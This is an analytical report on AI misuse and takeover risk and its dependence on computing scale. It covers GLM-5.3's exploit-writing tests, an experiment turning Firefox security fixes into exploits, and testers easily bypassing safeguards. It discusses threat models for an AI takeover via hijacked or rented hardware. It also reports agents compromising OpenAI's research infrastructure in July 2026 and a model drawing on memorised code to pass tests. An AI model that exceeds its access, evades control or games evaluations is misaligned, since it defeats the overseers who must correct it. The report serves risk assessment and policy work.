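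Both studies also used large closed models, so they don't directly measure what a small one could do. But the trial may be a fair guide to the small models of 2026. By April, a 27-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5's medium setting, though it was much worse at recalling facts. A novice using such a model would probably get at most slightly more help than the people in the trial did, and perhaps less.

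### Are the harms from small models catastrophic?

Puri, of the research organisation RAND, studied crimes and manipulation that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters might support. Puri broke down real disinformation campaigns, email frauds, voice-cloning scams and deepfake attacks into the text, images and audio an attacker would need. Puri then measured the computing power each item takes on an older data-centre chip, the Nvidia V100, and simulated campaigns of different sizes. Even the highest estimates required no more than ten of these chips, which together would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

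These figures show that computing power wouldn't hold an attacker back, but they don't show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri acknowledges that the ability of models this small isn't fully proven, but cites some evidence for it. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a group of humans. In another, people recognised fake faces from a much smaller model only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

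Some of the harm is already large. The FBI put losses from business email fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023, though that total covers many separate thefts, only some of which involved AI. Puri's disinformation case is a campaign of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. It may have influenced some voters, but it is very hard to show that it changed the result, and even a changed result would not be mass death or the breakdown of vital services. A forged message could conceivably start a war or a panic, though that would depend far more on who believed it than on the model that wrote it.

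None of the campaigns Puri simulated is therefore catastrophic in the sense used here. Puri mentions a deadly pathogen designed with AI as a harm that might need very little computing power, but the simulations don't include one. The work with bacterial viruses suggests that the computing power would be modest, but that the attacker would still need a laboratory and people who know how to use it.

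## What followed the release of a downloadable model with advanced hacking skill?

In late August 2026, Z.ai released the parameters of GLM-5.3. In one set of tests, the model wrote exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April because of its hacking skill. Several people had warned that such a model would do great damage in the wrong hands. The release is the closest thing to a field trial of those warnings, because tests can't show what criminals will do with a model once they have it.

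### How Z.ai built and released the model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model has 753 billion parameters and the same base as GLM-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training and calls the hacking skill "emergent" because it developed faster than the company expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

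The table shows Z.ai's own results. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real programs, and ExploitGym tests whether it can turn flaws into working exploits. ExploitBench awards points for each stage of an attack on the 41 Chrome flaws that Kimi K3 was tested on in July.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
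| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

The extra training raised the CyberGym score only a little but more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved. GLM-5.3 was still far behind the best closed models at building exploits, and Fable 5's lead may be larger than measured, because its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. CyberGym also barely measures the ability to find new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the launch, notes that the benchmark's creators checked 759 crashes from one search by hand and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

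The model card doesn't include the cost of the post-training, but the dates allow a rough guess. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 59 days before it announced the new model. Renting 1,000 data-centre chips for 59 days would cost about $2 million to $4 million at the prices used earlier, and renting 10,000 would cost $21 million to $42 million. Staff and practice environments would add to that, the number of chips Z.ai used is unknown, and the work may have begun before June. Even so, $42 million is less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

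This makes it less reassuring that further training added almost no hacking skill when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. Z.ai started from a much stronger model, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes an expanded programme of reinforcement learning in artificial practice environments. OpenAI's researchers had 264 competition puzzles for training. Adding the skill seems hard with little practice material but feasible for a mid-sized company with plenty of it. GLM-5.2's parameters were public, so another company could in principle have done the same, though a hobbyist could not have afforded it.

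Z.ai held back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety measures, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai also published a list of more than 2,400 security flaws that its GLM models had found, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

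Z.ai then released the model's parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Testers easily got past the model's safeguards, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could no longer control how people used the model. The company argued that defenders need open tools because attackers already have so many open targets.

### What outside testers found

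CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September. It judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model so far at cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry of Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. CAISI (2026) had found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model released four months before it, so by CAISI's estimates Z.ai's large gain in exploit-writing kept it from falling further behind but did not shorten the lag.

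Anthropic followed on 29 September. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference of six exploits could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its findings need independent support.

Some support came from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which ran ExploitBench itself. On 2 October the institute had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When it first tested GLM-5.3, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The score was low because GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs. The testers changed three settings that control how the model uses its reasoning, including whether it sees its earlier reasoning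 again, and the average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings, and Claude Opus 4.8, which the institute had tested for comparison, scored 5.22.

GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage on eight tasks, and on seven of these it ran code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 had not done that once in July. All 41 tasks cost the institute about $679, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's result corresponds to about 8.7 points and CAISI's to about 9.8, although CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task.

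A tester who had stopped after the first run would have cleared a model that can build working exploits, and an attacker can keep adjusting the settings. The institute's test could also overstate the model's skill. It ran one component of the browser alone, without the protections that normally surround it, and the flaws were public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen the answers in training.

To look for this kind of memory, the security research company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Remembering the original program makes a planted flaw much easier to spot, but it wouldn't help in the same way with a real, undiscovered flaw, because the original contains that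 flaw too. Scores from such tests therefore probably overstate how good the model is at finding undiscovered flaws.

Irregular's main test was harder to pass from memory. It consisted of 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Counting a single success is a reasonable way to judge the threat, since an attacker can retry, though it doesn't show that the model is reliable.

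### Attacking through published fixes

The most practical demonstration exploited the patch gap. Open-source developers usually publish the code that fixes a vulnerability before the new version reaches users. During this gap, anyone can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, while users still run the faulty version. Attackers have known about this for years, but turning a fix into an attack used to take a skilled person a good deal of time.

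*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it alone. Epoch aimed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest success took 12 hours. In each case, a user only had to open a web page and the attacker could read files on their computer, which could include saved passwords.

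Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. The whole project cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions, because the researchers also had to build a realistic test environment and try out their methods. A criminal group starting from nothing would face some of the same expenses, though later attacks would be cheap.

The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second flaw, which nobody had made public, to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues warn against concluding much from that failure, since a better method or a stronger downloadable model might succeed.

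The result weakens the concentration view's argument that vendors can fix vulnerabilities before anyone with a weaker model finds them. A public fix shows where to look for the flaw, so a weaker model doesn't have to find it on its own. A large defensive effort produces thousands of fixes, and attackers could use each one to target users who haven't installed it.

Defenders can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days, and much of the world's software is updated far less often. Closed-source programs are not entirely safe from this method either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out the flaws from updates to Windows, whose code is not public.

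### The warnings of spring and Lambert's reply

Most of the warnings dated from the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos from a flood of new exploits. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made a milder and more specific forecast that attackers would probably exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, which would raise the risk of large-scale disruption.

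On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters, Nathan Lambert argued that the strongest of these warnings had been wrong, because GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level of ability and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but that they would have continued existing trends at a faster pace rather than marked a sudden jump in risk. He added that critics of open models had in effect made a prediction that events could now refute.

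That last point is a fair challenge, but the quiet after GLM-5.3's release is poor evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released its own model openly in April. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start of several months, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open release would have given attackers the same ability at the same time. The defenders may have repaired many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 could otherwise have exploited, in which case the quiet is partly a result of Anthropic's decision to hold its model back.

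*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October after a month of alarming news, largely stands by Lambert's earlier argument but admits to some nervousness about it. Lambert now uses "fine" to mean an expensive and laborious change in how the industry maintains its software, and gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. Lambert worries that it may not take much to go from technology companies having to work much harder to public infrastructure failing.

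Lambert also used Epoch AI's experiment to show how far an exploit is from serious harm. The Firefox attack works only if the attacker sets up a suitable web page and people with a vulnerable browser visit it. Lambert accepts that this is quite possible, but shutting down a hospital takes many more steps than stealing one person's passwords.

### The critical flaws of October

A wave of disclosures that some people called Black October unsettled Lambert. It included critical flaws in GitLab, a widely used system for storing and managing code, and PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

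A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, that attackers are, or both. Lambert's best guess was that the industry had brought in more people and resources to repair its software. Lambert thought the disruption had so far been confined to companies running large digital products, though that could change.

Lambert also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month, but gives it little weight because thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before AI could help with them. The emergency teams that companies call after a break-in were reportedly strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, but strained teams also have less capacity to handle the next emergency.

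### What a few quiet months can show

By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco's account of Lambert's first article. But attribution is difficult because an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no records with its developer, and the victim usually cannot tell from the break-in which model was used. An attack could easily have involved GLM-5.3 without anyone but the attackers knowing.

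Attackers do use tools of this kind. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked, though 日本時事新聞 doesn't name the models. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GLM-5.3's parameters weren't yet public, so that attack can't be attributed to the release, but it shows that some attackers were already experimenting with such tools.

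A short period without a catastrophe is also statistically weak evidence. If the release had caused catastrophic attacks at a steady average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in the first three months would still be 78%. At an average of one a month, the chance would be only 5%. Three quiet months would therefore be strong evidence against a rapid collapse of society, but very weak evidence against an average of one disaster a year, which would be intolerable.

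Several explanations for the calm are plausible, and they lead to different expectations. Defenders may have used their head start well. Chrome's resistance fits this explanation, but Firefox's record fits it poorly. Mythos Preview had already proved very good at exploiting Firefox's flaws in the spring, yet a downloadable model still broke into six versions of the browser in the autumn. Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found, and most of the suspected flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still waiting for outside review in May.

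Attackers may be slow to adopt the model. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 750 gigabytes, so running it privately requires a large server. Using it through a commercial service is easier, and none of the services Epoch AI used refused its requests, but an attacker still has to build a system around the model. Criminals also have little reason to hurry if stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws already earn them money. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy. If so, a model that writes better exploits might change little by itself. Saxe expects much greater disruption once criminals use private AI agents for many tasks at once, with one person managing several agents through a whole break-in. Reorganising a criminal business in that way could take much longer than three months.

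The strongest warnings may also have been wrong about how directly hacking skill leads to disaster. Wiblin's "actual disaster" seems too strong for what followed GLM-5.3, at least in the first weeks, but Chmura's forecast of more attacks on known but unpatched flaws is still quite plausible. Lawfare calls the effort to keep such models from bad actors unwinnable and says governments should concentrate on strengthening their defences. If the head start explains most of the calm, the first serious harm should come in neglected software that Project Glasswing never covered, such as the old systems in a small hospital. If slow adoption explains most of the calm, attacks should increase over the next year even if nobody releases a stronger model.

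## Which catastrophes might still need very large computing power?

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but few people could run 10,000 copies of it at once. Anyone with the parameters has all of the model's skill, but how much work it does in a day depends on how many chips run it. The criminal teams of AI agents that Saxe expects would need hardware as well as a download, as would an AI system that tried to take control away from people.

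### What it takes to run many agents

Hundreds of agents can share one copy of the parameters on a server. Each time the agents write their next token, the chips read the parameters from memory, and one reading can serve all of them. The first agent therefore requires far more resources than each agent added after it.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes how Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model with a trillion parameters, runs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The compressed parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Each agent also needs a record of what it has read and written so far, which is about 0.3 gigabytes after 8,500 tokens and about 4 gigabytes after 128,000. The chips must reread this record for every new token, so a rack can serve far fewer agents on long jobs than on short ones.

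In September 2026, OpenAI ran one of the largest known fleets of agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and OpenAI staff passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent. The true total is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way.

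The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 410,000 a second. The table shows how much hardware that would take with Kimi K2.6, using Epoch AI's estimates of what the world's 48,000 racks of this type could produce at the end of 2025.

| Text each agent has to keep in view | Output of one rack (tokens per second) | Racks for 410,000 tokens per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 417,000 | 1 | about 70 |
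| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 3 to 4 | about 240 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,000 | 39 | about 2,800 |

OpenAI hasn't published the size of its model, which may need several times as much hardware. But a test with real coding jobs gives similar numbers for another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia reports that one of its new GB300 chips served 57.5 agents at once at an acceptable speed, while an older H200 served 1.4. At those rates, 10,000 agents would need about 170 GB300s or 7,100 H200s. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) cautions that Artificial Analysis staff set up the H200s while Nvidia tuned the GB300s, so the H200s may be able to serve more agents than this.

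Renting 7,100 older chips for 88 hours would cost about $1 million to $2 million at the prices used earlier. OpenAI executives put the actual cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Commercial prices for agents give a similar estimate. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer who ran 100 agents for a month for $1.3 million, or about $300,000 with cheaper settings. If those agents worked around the clock, each cost $4 to $18 an hour, so 880,000 agent-hours would cost $3.6 million to $16 million.

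A fleet of this size is therefore expensive but not frontier-scale. The 7,100 older chips are less than half a percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a mid-sized company could rent them for four days. But it couldn't rent the model, an internal system that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Running more copies of a weaker model doesn't help if that model can't produce the key idea at all.

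### A smaller discovery

Two months earlier, Anthropic had used far less computing power to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. One researcher, who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, supervised a team of agents, mostly by giving advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

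The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and doesn't rest on fundamentally new mathematics. This is worrying because many other systems may have weaknesses that known tools would expose if someone paid for a long enough search.

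OpenAI's own work included a comparably small project. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Those roughly 5,000 agent-hours are less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total and would cost $20,000 to $90,000 at the commercial prices above.

A patient group can also use less hardware by taking longer. In principle, 100 agents could do in a year the 880,000 agent-hours of work that OpenAI's agents did in 88 hours. The work wouldn't be quite the same, since OpenAI's agents built on one another's findings and switched to a better version of the model partway through. But a group searching for a flaw that nobody else knows about may have no deadline, in which case a large fleet mostly makes the search faster.

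### Does a catastrophe resemble a proof or a siege?

The HAWK and Navier–Stokes projects each had to succeed only once, and a computer could check the result. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to turn the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that software could verify, and the HAWK attack either recovers a key or doesn't. Finding a working exploit may likewise take a long search, but the attacker can tell when it has succeeded, and copying the exploit takes almost no effort. The code for the HAWK attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had set as a challenge.

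Agents are much less useful where checking their work is slow. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack requires far too much computation for anyone to test it by running it. The model found the improved attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. In biology, 10,000 agents could propose designs far faster than any laboratory could test them, so adding more agents would soon stop helping.

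Other harms require an attacker to keep succeeding while people fight back. Suppose a group wants to keep 1,000 industrial sites out of action, and defenders recover each site after two days on average. The group has to disable 500 sites a day. If each takes 20 agent-hours, it needs 10,000 agent-hours a day, or about 420 agents running continuously. At $4 to $18 an hour, that costs $40,000 to $180,000 a day. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a sustained attack could need hundreds of agents without needing the resources of a leading AI company. If defenders recovered each site in two hours, the same attack would need 10,000 agents.

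### Why a takeover might need frontier scale

The most extreme case is an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control over human institutions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Such a system would have to defeat or outlast governments, companies and other AI systems. There are three main reasons to think this could happen only with frontier-scale resources.

One reason some catastrophes might still need very large computing power is that the most capable systems appear first at the largest developers, because of the performance effect. A system able to outwit everyone else would probably be more capable than any other system at the time. A leaked copy, or an equivalent model built months later, would face stronger systems.

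Another reason is that the usual route to such a system runs through automated AI research, where AI improves the next AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher's use of agents was worth over $600 a day at commercial prices, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that this spending was doubling roughly every month. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, but the company says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

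A small company can afford $600 a day. Testing the agents' ideas costs more, because finding out whether a new training method works requires training models with it. An experiment of 10²² FLOP costs about $25,000 in rented chips, so a million dollars buys only 40 of them. OpenAI says computing power already limits its research and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Clever agents could choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but small experiments could easily miss a method that, like the Transformer, helps mainly at large scale.

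The third reason is that a rogue system would need hardware to run its copies, and a few companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how much computing power the leading developers used in December 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

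| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at that time. By Nvidia's figures, one megawatt can run 2,600 DeepSeek agents on H200s or 61,400 on GB300s, so 1.9 gigawatts could run between 5 million and 117 million agents. The true number is lower, because these figures leave out the power used by cooling and other equipment. Still, if OpenAI used its chips to run agents, they could outnumber a rogue fleet of 10,000 by hundreds to one.

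Leading companies' advantage in computing power may grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the example of two leading companies that start with 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the rest of the industry. They would have about 80% after five years. Epoch AI treats this as an illustration, not a forecast, because such growth would soon run into the limits of chip production.

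Several things weaken the argument. The leading companies' chips are already in use (OpenAI split its chips about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025), and a company might not notice an attack in time to redirect them. The remaining 29% of computing power comes to nearly 6 million H100s, enough to hide a fleet of several thousand chips many times over. And a system that a leading company builds already runs on frontier-scale hardware.

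That last possibility is no longer purely theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training for two weeks. The incident was far from a takeover, and the company could still turn the service off. But it supports the concentration view's claim that serious control problems will appear first in a few companies, where supervisors would know to look.

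### Could a better algorithm make the hardware unnecessary?

All of this assumes that powerful AI will keep needing as much hardware as it does now, which Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) disputes. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. If he is right, a small team could go from an unimpressive program to one far beyond human ability within weeks or months, and the rest of the world would have had no reason to prepare.

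Byrnes starts from the human brain, which invented farming, science and rockets without any change to its basic design. That design has to fit in the genome, which is small, so Byrnes infers that the learning method behind it is fairly simple. Byrnes thinks most of it is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has to learn almost everything it knows. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text. To get one to run a restaurant, developers might collect thousands of managers' emails or build a simulated restaurant for practice, whereas a person can take the job and work out how to do it.

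The computing power needed to imitate a brain is very uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the peak speed of one data-centre chip, is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Carlsmith saw a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP per second, which would take a million such chips. These estimates cover only hardware and do not predict when anyone will find the software.

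Byrnes's guess is harder to support for training. One reader of the essay estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and that this much computation would cost about $200,000, falling to $30,000 in five years. At the higher prices used earlier, it would cost about $750,000, which a small company could still afford. But one data-centre chip running at a quarter of its peak would take 38 years to do it. Training on a single gaming card would be practical only if the brain uses much less computation than this estimate or if the new method learns far faster than a child.

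Critics in the *Foom & Doom 1* discussion also doubt that the discovery would come suddenly. A partial version of a better method should already be useful, so large companies would probably notice it and improve it with their own hardware before anyone completed it in a basement. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative fields, but offers Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as examples. Other readers pointed out that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's learning method without finding it, and that several alternatives to the Transformer perform only about as well. The similar performance could mean that scale matters more than design, or that all these designs share the same limitation.

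Later events count against part of this argument. Byrnes expected language models to struggle to go far beyond what people already know, but in 2026 they answered a question about fluids that had been open since the 1930s. Byrnes could reply that mathematics is unusual because software can check each answer, which it can't do for decisions about running a restaurant. Whatever language models achieve, the brain still shows that general intelligence can run on very little power. This makes a small-hardware route possible, but it is weak evidence that anyone will find it soon.

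If someone does find such a simple algorithm, it will most likely be a leading company with thousands of research agents. That would give only limited protection, because an employee could memorize the algorithm, making it even easier to leak than a model's parameters.

### A plan to restrict small clusters and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, takes seriously the possibility that catastrophic AI could be built with less than frontier-scale computing power, and has proposed controls far below that scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.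 Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep together more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. States would also restrict research into better general-purpose algorithms, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

At a quarter of their peak speed, 16 such chips would take 29 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on chips would therefore work mainly by making larger secret runs very slow. But if better methods cut the necessary computation threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. The permitted cluster could then train it in five weeks. At the sixfold rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, the same reduction would take about two and a half years. This is why the plan restricts research as well as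 hardware. Without the research restrictions, Scher and colleagues expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

They rely on the small number of people able to advance the field, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would interview these researchers, and states would protect whistleblowers. These measures would be hard to apply to the person in Byrnes's scenario, who might be an obscure academic experimenting with toy models. They also become less reliable as AI agents learn to do the research, because a government may not know that agents are doing it on a rented server.

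When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. This suggests that limits on one kind of research may mostly shift the effort to other kinds unless they cover those too.

Another objection is that the plan would give governments new powers over private computers and scientific work, which some governments could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also admit that the political will for the plan doesn't exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the link between training compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, so any fixed compute limit is an uncertain guide to danger.

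The plan has also weakened over time. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, because controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Training Z.ai's GLM-4.7 already took over four times the proposed maximum computing power, and a ban on new training runs wouldn't take its stronger successors out of circulation. Sixteen H200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as 16 H100s, could run about 22 DeepSeek agents. Based on the agent-hours above, those agents could do as much work as the Euler project in nine days, but would need four and a half years to reach the Navier–Stokes total.

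### Getting scale without owning it

An attacker can rent chips instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, along with part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. A customer of that size can't stay hidden, but one that rents a few hundred chips for a week looks much like any other start-up. The cloud company can check who is paying and cut off a customer it suspects, so renting suits a short search better than a long campaign.

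A thief who stole the parameters of a closed model would gain capabilities that weaker downloadable models lack, but would still need computers to run it. A government could use its own data centres. A criminal group might have only a few servers, which could be enough to find one serious flaw but not to match the scale at which the developer can run the model.

Hijacked computers are free to the attacker, but most are unsuitable for running a large model. The compressed parameters of Kimi K2.6 would fill the memory of 16 top gaming graphics cards, and cards in different homes can't exchange data nearly fast enough to work as one machine. A large network of hijacked home computers could run many separate copies of a small model, which might be useful for fraud or for simple attacks on poorly protected targets. Hijacking a data centre would provide far more computing power, but the owner pays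 for the electricity and would want to regain control of the chips.

Chips can also reach people who aren't supposed to have them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, enough to buy nearly 100,000 H100s at the price implied by MIRI's figures. Smuggling on this scale shows that a determined state can get around controls, but it probably requires help from large companies and is little evidence of what a small group could do.

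### Which catastrophes depend on scale

Releasing a contagious pathogen is the clearest case of a catastrophe that could follow from one success. Running more AI agents would do little to ease the laboratory work before the release, and the attacker would need no more computing power once the disease was spreading from person to person.

A self-spreading cyberattack on widely used software is similar. Finding the flaw might cost $100,000 or several million dollars, and using a better model would improve the odds more than running a larger number of weak ones. After that, the victims' own machines would supply most of the computing power needed to spread the attack. The first group to find such a flaw may well need a leading model, but anyone who obtained the finished attack could use it with an ordinary computer.

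Keeping power or water systems out of service for weeks takes sustained effort. The number of AI systems an attacker must run depends on how quickly defenders restore service, and a well-funded group could probably afford enough of them if defenders were slow. Defenders could raise the attacker's daily costs by making repairs faster, but they can't undo the release of a pathogen.

Rapid self-improvement through automated research probably needs frontier-scale resources with today's methods, because the experiments are expensive. A takeover probably needs them too, since the system would face opponents with millions of chips. The main exceptions are a much more efficient algorithm, which nobody is known to have, and a system that takes over the hardware it already runs on. In the second case, one undetected break-in at a leading company could provide all the computing power needed for the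 rest of the takeover.

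## Would rules triggered by computing power catch the dangerous models?

No government has adopted limits as strict as the ones MIRI proposed, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that use compute thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Whether such a law would catch a model like GLM-5.3 depends on how high the threshold is and what counts towards it.

### The thresholds in late 2026

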